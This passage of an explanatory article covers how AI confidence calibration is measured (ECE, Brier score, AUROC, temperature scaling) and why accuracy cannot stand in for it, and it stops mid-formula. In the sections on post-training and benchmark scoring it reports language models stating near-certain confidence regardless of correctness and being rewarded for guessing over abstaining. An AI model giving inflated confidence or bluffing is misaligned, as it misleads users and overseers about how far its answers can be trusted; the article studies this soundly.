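# Common errors in judging AI confidence: accuracy taken for calibration, tests on familiar data only, and change over time ignored

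## What calibration is and how it is scored

An AI system is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Suppose a clinic's image classifier labels a photograph of a patient's skin "eczema" with confidence 0.9, and a nurse has to choose between starting treatment and referring the patient to a dermatologist. Suppose also that treating the wrong condition costs as much as eight referrals, and treating the right one costs nothing extra. If nine in ten answers at 0.9 are right, treatment costs 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 referrals on average, so the nurse should treat. If only eight in ten are right, treatment costs 1.6 referrals on average, so the nurse should refer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar case, in which a human doctor should take over when a diagnosis network has low confidence. That policy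 fails if the network is often wrong at high confidence.

Calibration is a much older idea than neural networks. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and meteorologists were scoring forecasts this way by 1950. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 metrics proposed for classifiers and object detectors.

Evaluators still tend to trust figures like the nurse's 0.9 on inadequate evidence in three ways. They infer that the classifier's confidence is sound because the classifier is accurate. They find its confidence sound on held-out photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, and infer that it will be sound on the clinic's own patients. Or they find it sound on the day of the test and infer that it still is a year or two later. These inferences are understandable, and the first is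 hard to avoid because accuracy is often all that a developer publishes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being right. An image classifier assigns a probability to every label it can choose from, and its confidence is normally the probability of the label it picks. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition that has to hold at every confidence level *p*:

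$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Out of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of answers that are right, and underconfident when it is lower. If the clinic's classifier is right on 80% of its answers at 0.9, it is overconfident by ten percentage points at that level.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.9 always differs from the outcome by 0.1 or 0.9, and one case can't show whether that confidence was appropriate. The same definition applies to risk models, which output the probability of an event, such as death within 30 days, instead of the probability that an answer is right.

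Discrimination is a separate property from calibration. It is how well a score ranks cases, such as right answers above wrong ones. A model could give every right answer a confidence of 0.55 and every wrong answer 0.45. It would rank the answers perfectly but be badly calibrated, because all of its answers at 0.55 would be right, rather than 55% of them, and none at 0.45 would be, rather than 45%. A model can also have good calibration and no discrimination, which matters more in practice because such a model scores well on the most popular calibration metric.

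### Where a language model's confidence comes from

It is less obvious which number to use as a language model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three sources. The first is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, which an evaluator can combine into a score for the whole answer. Multiplying these probabilities lowers the score of an answer just for being long, so researchers often take the geometric mean. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36, and the cube root of that is 0.71. The second source is the number the model writes when asked for its confidence, such as "80%". The third is behaviour, such as hedging ("I think", "might") or declining to answer.

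A model's stated confidence and its token confidence can disagree by a lot. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option exam questions. The models got 16 to 29% right. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence on the same questions. On four easier benchmarks, neither signal was consistently better calibrated, so the gap seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Models this small may also not be a good guide to large ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence within a run, so the stated number is mostly not a readout of those probabilities.

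Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer constant and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, the change of context reversed whether token or stated confidence was better calibrated.

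Users mostly see a model's wording rather than a number. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key referent missing, and coded the hedges that the models produced unprompted. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges carry some information, but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would often be wrong. The coding is somewhat uncertain because the two raters agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge until they re-read the definitions and scored the hedges again. Still, a claim that "the model is calibrated" means little unless the evaluator says which signal of confidence was measured.

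### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Suppose the clinic checks ten of its classifier's answers. The classifier gave five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gave the other five a confidence of 0.6, and three of those are right. Overall accuracy is 70%, and average confidence is 75%.

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The clinic's answers give one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one below it, at (0.9, 0.8). Guo and colleagues point out that the plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a few cases.

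The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number and puts the counts back in. The evaluator sorts the *N* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers *n* in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

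For the clinic this is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05, so confidence is off by five percentage points on average.

That number is easy to explain, which is surely part of why people like it. But the formula takes absolute values, so nobody can tell from 0.05 whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident. They also can't tell that the whole error is in the answers at 0.9, which are the ones the nurse would act on.

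ECE also depends on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example of nine predictions with an ECE of 0.104 when sorted into five equal-width bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give an ECE of about 0.18. In wide bins, overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out. Narrow bins hold so few answers that chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero on a finite test.

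### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. At the clinic, the four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. The three right answers at 0.6 add 0.16 each, and the two wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 0.04 + 0.81 + 0.48 + 0.72 = 2.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.205.

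The attraction of squaring shows up in a line of algebra. If an answer's true chance of being right is *q* and the model gives it confidence *c*, the expected contribution to the score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is zero only when *c* equals *q*, so a developer cannot improve the expected score by setting the confidence above or below the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. For the clinic, the answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 each on average, the answers at 0.6 contribute 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the mean of the two is again 0.205.

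Comparing each group's accuracy with the overall accuracy splits the score further. Write *a* with a subscript for the share of right answers in a group that has the same confidence, and *a* with a bar for the share over all answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

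Reliability is the calibration part. It measures the gap between confidence and frequency, so lower is better, despite the name. At the clinic it is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the overall accuracy of 0.7, and higher is better. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.010. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. Combining the three terms gives 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205.

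Most of the clinic's score is therefore uncertainty, which changing the confidence cannot affect. When the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, this term depends on the model's accuracy. Lane describes it as inherent to the data and unrelated to the classifier, which is true only in cases like weather forecasting, where the forecast has no effect on whether it rains. A Brier score of 0.205 is hard to interpret without its parts, because good ranking can offset poor calibration, and high accuracy can offset weakness in both.

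Lane also notes that if every answer has a slightly different confidence, as with most neural networks, each group contains one answer, so resolution and uncertainty cancel exactly and reliability equals the whole score. To get a useful split, the evaluator has to bin the answers first, but then the split holds only approximately and again depends on an arbitrary choice of bins.

### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler meaning than its name. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

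$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. The clinic has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer does in 3, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half gives (8 + 5) / 21, or about 0.62.

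AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the classifier gave 0.99 and 0.51 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the AUROC would still be 0.62, but the ECE would rise from 0.05 to 0.14. An evaluator who knows only the AUROC therefore cannot tell whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% probability.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results on factual questions and found that the AUROC of language models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded reached 0.56, barely above chance. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that has an AUROC of 0.71 and is wrong 25% of the time. Even with good calibration, a developer who reduced this model's error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would lose 52% of its correct answers.

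### The constant predictor

If the clinic's classifier instead reported a confidence of 0.7 for every answer, its diagnoses would stay the same and seven in ten would still be right. All ten answers would fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE would improve to zero. But the nurse would know only that 70% of answers are right, and would have lost her only way to tell safer answers from riskier ones.

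Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy on a test set can produce calibrated confidence scores for that set by assigning that accuracy to every answer, without access to the model or looking at any individual case. Yona and colleagues likewise note that a model's wording can match its error rate perfectly if it hedges every answer equally, but the user then can't tell which answers to doubt.

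Flagging errors with low confidence is, strictly, discrimination rather than calibration, though the two are easy to confuse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors with low confidence, and they attribute the difference to calibration. But a model that gives every answer 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated and flags no errors, as their own example of a constant 0.7 implies.

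The trick does worsen the other two metrics. Every pair of answers ties in confidence, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Resolution falls to zero, and the Brier score rises from 0.205 to 0.210. The rise is small because the clinic's original confidences only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Recalibration and temperature scaling

Recalibration means adjusting a trained model's confidence with extra labelled data, without retraining the model. If the clinic had enough labelled photographs to be sure that answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time (five is nowhere near enough), it could relabel 0.9 as 0.8 and leave 0.6 alone. Here are the ten answers under all three sets of confidences:

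| Confidence attached | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

Relabelling removes the reliability term but doesn't change the ranking, so the nurse still can't tell which of the answers at 0.8 is wrong.

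The usual method for neural networks is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant, the temperature, before the model converts them into probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits labelled data the network did not train on. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and so lowers confidence. The chosen answer never changes, because the highest score stays the highest. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling on a 110-layer image classifier and cut its ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 without changing its accuracy.

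## Why accuracy cannot stand in for calibration

Suppose the developer of the clinic's classifier reports that it labelled 90% of a test set correctly. The nurse reads "eczema, 0.95" and assumes that about 95% of such answers are right. Written out in full, her reasoning has two premises:

1. The classifier is right on 90% of its answers.
2. If a classifier is right on 90% of its answers, its confidence matches how often it is right.

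The developer published the first premise. Hardly anyone states the second, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A calibrated classifier with 90% accuracy must have an average confidence of 0.9, and the nurse can't tell from the accuracy figure alone whether this one does. Even an average of 0.9 wouldn't show that the classifier is calibrated, because overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel out underconfidence at another.

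Assume for now that the clinic's patients resemble the people in the test set. The second premise fails even then.

### One set of answers, many confidences

A neural network computes a raw score *z* for each of its *K* labels, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At temperature *T*, label *i* gets

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take a photograph for which three labels have the scores 2, 1 and 0:

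| Temperature | Eczema (score 2) | Psoriasis (score 1) | Ringworm (score 0) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | Eczema |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Eczema |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Eczema |

The answer is the same each time, whatever the scores, so accuracy cannot change. The division and the exponential both keep the scores in the same order, and every label has the same denominator.

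Changing the temperature can change confidence a great deal. If the classifier is right on 67% of the photographs with these scores, it is calibrated on them at temperature 1, underconfident by 16 points at temperature 2 and overconfident by 20 points at temperature 0.5. Guo and colleagues note that confidence approaches 1/*K* as the temperature rises and 1 as it falls towards zero. A classifier with three labels and 90% accuracy could therefore have almost any average confidence between 0.33 and 1, so the second premise is false as a general rule.

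A reasonable objection is that the temperature isn't arbitrary, because training sets the scale of the scores. The usual training losses are proper scores, like the Brier score, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) points out that minimising such a loss on unlimited data would give a perfectly calibrated model. The methods that make networks accurate may also tend to make them calibrated. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer has differed between generations of models.

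### What the difference costs over 1,000 answers

Suppose two classifiers each answer 1,000 cases and get 900 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.99. The second gives 0.95 to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and 0.70 to the other 200, of which 140 are right, so it is calibrated at both levels. A clinic accepts any answer with confidence above 0.9 unchecked and sends the rest to a dermatologist. With the first classifier, all 100 errors go unchecked; with the second, 40 do.

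All 100 of the first classifier's errors go through. The second lets 40 errors through and refers the other 60 to the dermatologist, along with 140 correct answers. If a wrong treatment counts as eight referrals, as before, the first classifier's total is 100 × 8 = 800 referrals and the second's is 40 × 8 + 200 = 520. The second has the lower total whenever an error counts as more than about 3.3 referrals.

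It would be too quick to credit all of this to calibration. The second classifier also ranks its answers, which the first doesn't do at all. To separate the two effects, imagine a third classifier that sorts the cases exactly as the second does but gives 0.99 and 0.93 instead of 0.95 and 0.70:

| Confidence on 800 answers / on 200 answers | ECE | AUROC | Errors accepted | Answers reviewed | Cost in referrals |
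|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.95 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.72 | 40 | 200 | 520 |
| 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.078 | 0.72 | 100 | 0 | 800 |

The classifier that reports 0.99 or 0.93 has the information the clinic needs, but its inflated numbers put every answer above the threshold. Recalibrating it would save 280 referrals. Recalibrating the classifier that always reports 0.99 would only make it always report 0.90. All three classifiers have the same accuracy, so they would look interchangeable if a developer published only that figure.

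A difference in accuracy between models can easily matter more than a difference in calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and let a user ignore low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty each. The more accurate classifier's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate one had the lower total penalty as long as the user ignored no more than 70% of the answers, and the same held for the other model families they compared. This is hardly surprising given the size of the two gaps, and they add that penalties in real use may be more complicated. Accuracy is often a good reason to choose a model, but it is a much weaker reason to believe the model's confidence.

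### What high accuracy does guarantee

The inference does contain some truth. Suppose no group of answers is underconfident, so that in every bin average confidence is at least as high as accuracy. The absolute values in the ECE then make no difference, and the sum collapses:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b) = \overline{\text{confidence}} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

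Because confidence can't exceed 1, a model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average. At 90% accuracy the limit is ten points, and a classifier that always reports 0.99 confidence is overconfident by nine.

The condition about underconfidence is necessary because a classifier with ten labels could be right 99% of the time and still give every answer a confidence of 0.11, for an ECE of 0.88. The overconfident groups alone always stay within the limit, because each can add no more to the ECE than its share of the errors.

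This limit helps to explain why two of the networks Guo and colleagues tested had an unusually low ECE. Before recalibration, most of their networks had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. The two exceptions were a network that read house numbers (0.0044) and one that sorted news articles by topic (0.0085). Their ECE was low largely because they were wrong on only 1.98% and 2.97% of the test cases, which left few errors to be overconfident about. Guo and colleagues observe that the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on other datasets.

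Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, so the Brier score is never lower than its reliability term. It exceeds that term by at most the uncertainty, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and only 0.0099 at 99%. For a very accurate model, the Brier score is therefore almost a direct measure of calibration. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner prove more generally that a proper score gives an upper bound on calibration error, and that the bound tightens as accuracy approaches 100%.

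Unfortunately, the limit is an average over all answers, and people mostly need confidence for the answers that are wrong. Write *a* for accuracy:

$$\overline{\text{confidence}} = a \times \overline{\text{confidence}}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \times \overline{\text{confidence}}_{\text{wrong}}$$

When accuracy *a* is 0.99, raising the average confidence of the wrong answers from 0.5 to 1 raises the overall average by only 0.005. At that accuracy, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 1.0 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, which looks excellent, even though its wrong answers also get 1.0. If it answers a million questions a day, it makes 10,000 errors a day, and the confidence scores give no warning of any of them.

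The problem is worse for rare events. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have melanoma, and a classifier answers "no melanoma" for everyone with 0.999 confidence. It is right 99% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.009. But it gives each patient a melanoma risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate of 1%. A nurse who refers anyone with a risk above 0.5% would therefore refer nobody, when she would refer everyone if the classifier gave the true rate.

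Gruber and Buettner note that a doctor may act on a modest probability of an aggressive cancer even when another diagnosis is more likely. They warn that calling a model calibrated because its top answers are calibrated can give a false sense of security, and they prove that the expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero while the full set of probabilities is far from calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise a similar worry about automated systems, where language models can take actions to which they assign very low probabilities and which standard calibration metrics would miss.

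### Image classifiers: a bad trend, then a partial reversal

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found poor calibration in larger networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1998 design, with the 110-layer classifier from the temperature-scaling example, a ResNet of a 2016 design. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE before recalibration was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. The gap was smaller on the ten-class version, where the ResNet's ECE was 0.046 and LeNet's was 0.030.

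Guo and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Making a ResNet deeper or wider could lower its error rate but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train, slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, continued to improve calibration beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but they propose a mechanism.

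The training loss for one photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. For a correct answer, the loss is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. Once a large network labels almost every training photograph correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. It still makes mistakes on new photographs, and it becomes more confident in those too. In one CIFAR-100 training run, Guo and colleagues found that test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the test photographs got worse. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen progress and missed the rising loss.

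Temperature scaling easily corrected most of the miscalibration, though. It cut the ResNet's ECE to 0.013 but LeNet's only to 0.020, so the ResNet became the better calibrated of the two. The method adjusts one constant per network and changes none of the answers, so this result demonstrates the temperature argument on real models.

The trend didn't last. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, even without recalibration. These included the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the convolutions of earlier image networks. They concluded that accurate networks have no general tendency to be badly calibrated.

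Calibration still can't be inferred from accuracy. Within most model families, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but somewhat worse calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Longer training also raised accuracy and made calibration somewhat worse. More training data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration: for one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 as the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 12.8 million and then 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, but they leave the reason open. An evaluator who knew only a model's accuracy could not have told which family it came from or whether it was well calibrated.

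### Language models: what post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then use post-training to make it follow instructions, reason and produce answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared calibration before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves, and they describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also mention a 2026 experiment in which instruction-tuned models were much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

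GPT-4 is several generations old, and post-training has changed since then. Two studies from 2026 cover newer methods. Their training experiments use small models, but the methods are close to those behind current reasoning models.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence attached to it. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, separately on maths and programming problems.

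In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for every token in answers the student has written, including the tokens that state a confidence. In the versions they tested, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Suppose the student would get a question right 40% of the time, and the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, 95% of the time. Imitating the teacher improves the student's answers, but also trains the student to state a confidence of about 0.95 without having the solution. They tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B on science questions and on tool use, where the model has to call outside software correctly.

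This table gives the results before and after training. The distillation rows are for a method called SDFT. The last column is the ECE of a hypothetical model that has the same final accuracy and gives every answer a confidence of 1.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths, token confidence | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.396 |
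| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths, stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.680 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0% → 49.1% | 0.587 → 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% → 67.6% | 0.324 → 0.321 | 0.324 |
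| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8% → 45.2% | 0.492 → 0.429 | 0.548 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4% → 67.6% | 0.367 → 0.304 | 0.324 |

Both papers describe training that makes overconfidence worse, yet the ECE fell in every row except HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, where it rose slightly. A model with 94.4% accuracy can have at most 0.056 of overconfidence, so part of the ECE of 0.083 there must be underconfidence. At first sight, the table supports using accuracy as a proxy for calibration, since accuracy rose and the ECE mostly fell.

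The last column suggests a less favorable interpretation. If a model gives every answer a confidence near 1, its ECE is about one minus its accuracy, so the ECE falls by a point for every point of accuracy gained, even if the confidence carries no information. The distilled Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on tool use averaged 0.996, and its ECE of 0.321 is almost the same as if its confidence had always been 1.0. Ma and colleagues say that ECE can fall trivially during reinforcement learning because accuracy rises.

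Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In the maths experiments, the AUROC of the model's token confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and that of its stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues report how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085, since nearly every pair ties when nearly every answer has a confidence of 1.0.

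Whether overconfidence itself increased is less clear than either paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widens the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but in their own figures the gap narrows in all eight comparisons of a distilled model with its base model. Average confidence rose in all eight, and accuracy rose more. On science questions, for instance, Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1 with SDFT and to 12.9 with SDPO, a second distillation method.

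Ma and colleagues have better support for their claim, but only for token confidence. They use a variant of the ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. On the maths benchmarks, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. However, the 0.362 conflicts with the formula they print, under which the variant can never be larger than the ordinary ECE, which they give as 0.248. Presumably they averaged over the overconfident answers alone. (The 0.248 is also slightly off, because the five benchmark figures behind it average 0.263.) Token confidence therefore probably did become more inflated where it was already too high, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

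The clearest evidence that accuracy cannot stand in for calibration comes from the two teams' remedies, which cut calibration error (ECE) by more than half but barely changed accuracy. Each team compared two versions of the same starting model on the same task. Ma and colleagues gave the model one reward for its answer and a separate one for its stated confidence. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 40.0% right with an ECE of 0.515 after ordinary training, and 41.6% right with an ECE of 0.188 after training with the separate reward. Zhang and colleagues had the student attempt each question several times and replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of attempts that succeeded. For Olmo-3-7B on science questions, this change lowered the ECE from 0.429 to 0.176, while accuracy was 45.2% without it and 44.8% with it.

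How far this carries over to the largest models is an open question. Zhang and colleagues also tested commercial models and large open-weight ones on science questions, and almost all of them were overconfident, including the more accurate ones. When they distilled Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters with SDFT, stated confidence stayed near 1 at every size. They call this a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", which seems too strong, because if confidence stays near 1 while accuracy improves with size, the gap between them shrinks. Still, the result is a reason not to expect scale alone to produce informative confidence.

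### Why accuracy remains the proxy

Developers don't publish calibration results beside accuracy, even though accuracy is an unreliable guide to calibration. The nine reports and model cards that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed contain results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. For most of those benchmarks, a calibration score needs only a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is right. The evaluators already have the judgement and can ask the model for a confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore blame convention rather than difficulty. They exclude open-ended writing, where researchers haven't settled what counts as the model's confidence or even as a correct answer.

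Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases. It also covers only what developers publish. A laboratory may well measure calibration internally, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen. The GPT-4 report shows that a leading developer was able to publish calibration results in 2023, but according to the review, later releases didn't continue the practice.

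Scoring rules add to the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *q* of being right, it earns *q* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better even at *q* = 0.01. Developers who train and select models for their benchmark scores will therefore favour models that always answer.

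Kalai and colleagues propose to make confident errors cost more than abstentions. Suppose a wrong answer loses *m* points. Guessing then earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*m* on average, which is positive only when

$$q > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

With *m* = 3, a model should answer only if *q*, its chance of being right, is above 75%. To do well under this rule, it needs a usable estimate of *q*, at least near that threshold.

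The argument explains bluffing better than it explains miscalibrated confidence. A model could guess on every question and still attach a calibrated confidence of 0.2 to its weak guesses without lowering its benchmark score, because ordinary scoring penalises abstention but does not count stated confidence. A better rule for abstentions would give developers a reason to care about confidence, but someone would still have to check whether answers given at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

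Medical researchers often treat discrimination the way others treat accuracy, as a substitute for calibration. Those who build risk models usually lead with the AUROC or the C-index, a similar measure for data on when an event happens. Liu, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, audited 101 AI models that predict heart attacks, strokes and related diseases of the arteries. Nearly all had a discrimination figure, with a median of 0.79, but 59 had no interpretable evidence of calibration. The auditors did not count a Brier score alone as such evidence, which is sensible because the score also reflects much besides calibration. Some of the 59 studies may therefore have reported a Brier score.

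They also tested whether models with better discrimination had more complete evidence. For each model, they counted how many of five things were missing: a calibration assessment, a test on an outside population, an analysis of clinical usefulness, a defined prediction period, and materials that would let others reproduce the model. Among the 96 models with the necessary data, the rank correlation between discrimination and the number of gaps was −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models in the top quarter for discrimination were about as likely as the rest to have four or five gaps, although the estimate was imprecise. These results concern what was reported, so some of the 59 models may be well calibrated, and the correlation is for all five gaps together rather than for calibration alone. Still, the results suggest that readers shouldn't assume from an impressive AUROC that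 someone has checked the probabilities.

Discrimination is in one respect a worse proxy for calibration than accuracy is, because it does not limit average overconfidence. If a calibrated model gives every patient a heart attack risk below 50%, doubling those risks does not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but the model then predicts twice as many heart attacks as will occur. A clinic that prescribes a preventive drug above a 10% risk would start treating patients whose real risk is just over 5%.

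## Comparing the calibration of models that differ in accuracy

Even when an evaluator measures calibration instead of inferring it from accuracy, accuracy still affects the usual metrics. A difference between two models' ECE or Brier scores can therefore partly reflect a difference in how often they are right.

Take two models that give every answer a confidence of 0.9. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. All of a model's answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.1 for the more accurate model and 0.3 for the other. In the Brier score, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81:

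$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.17 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$$

The two models report exactly the same confidence and differ only in accuracy. For any constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a*,

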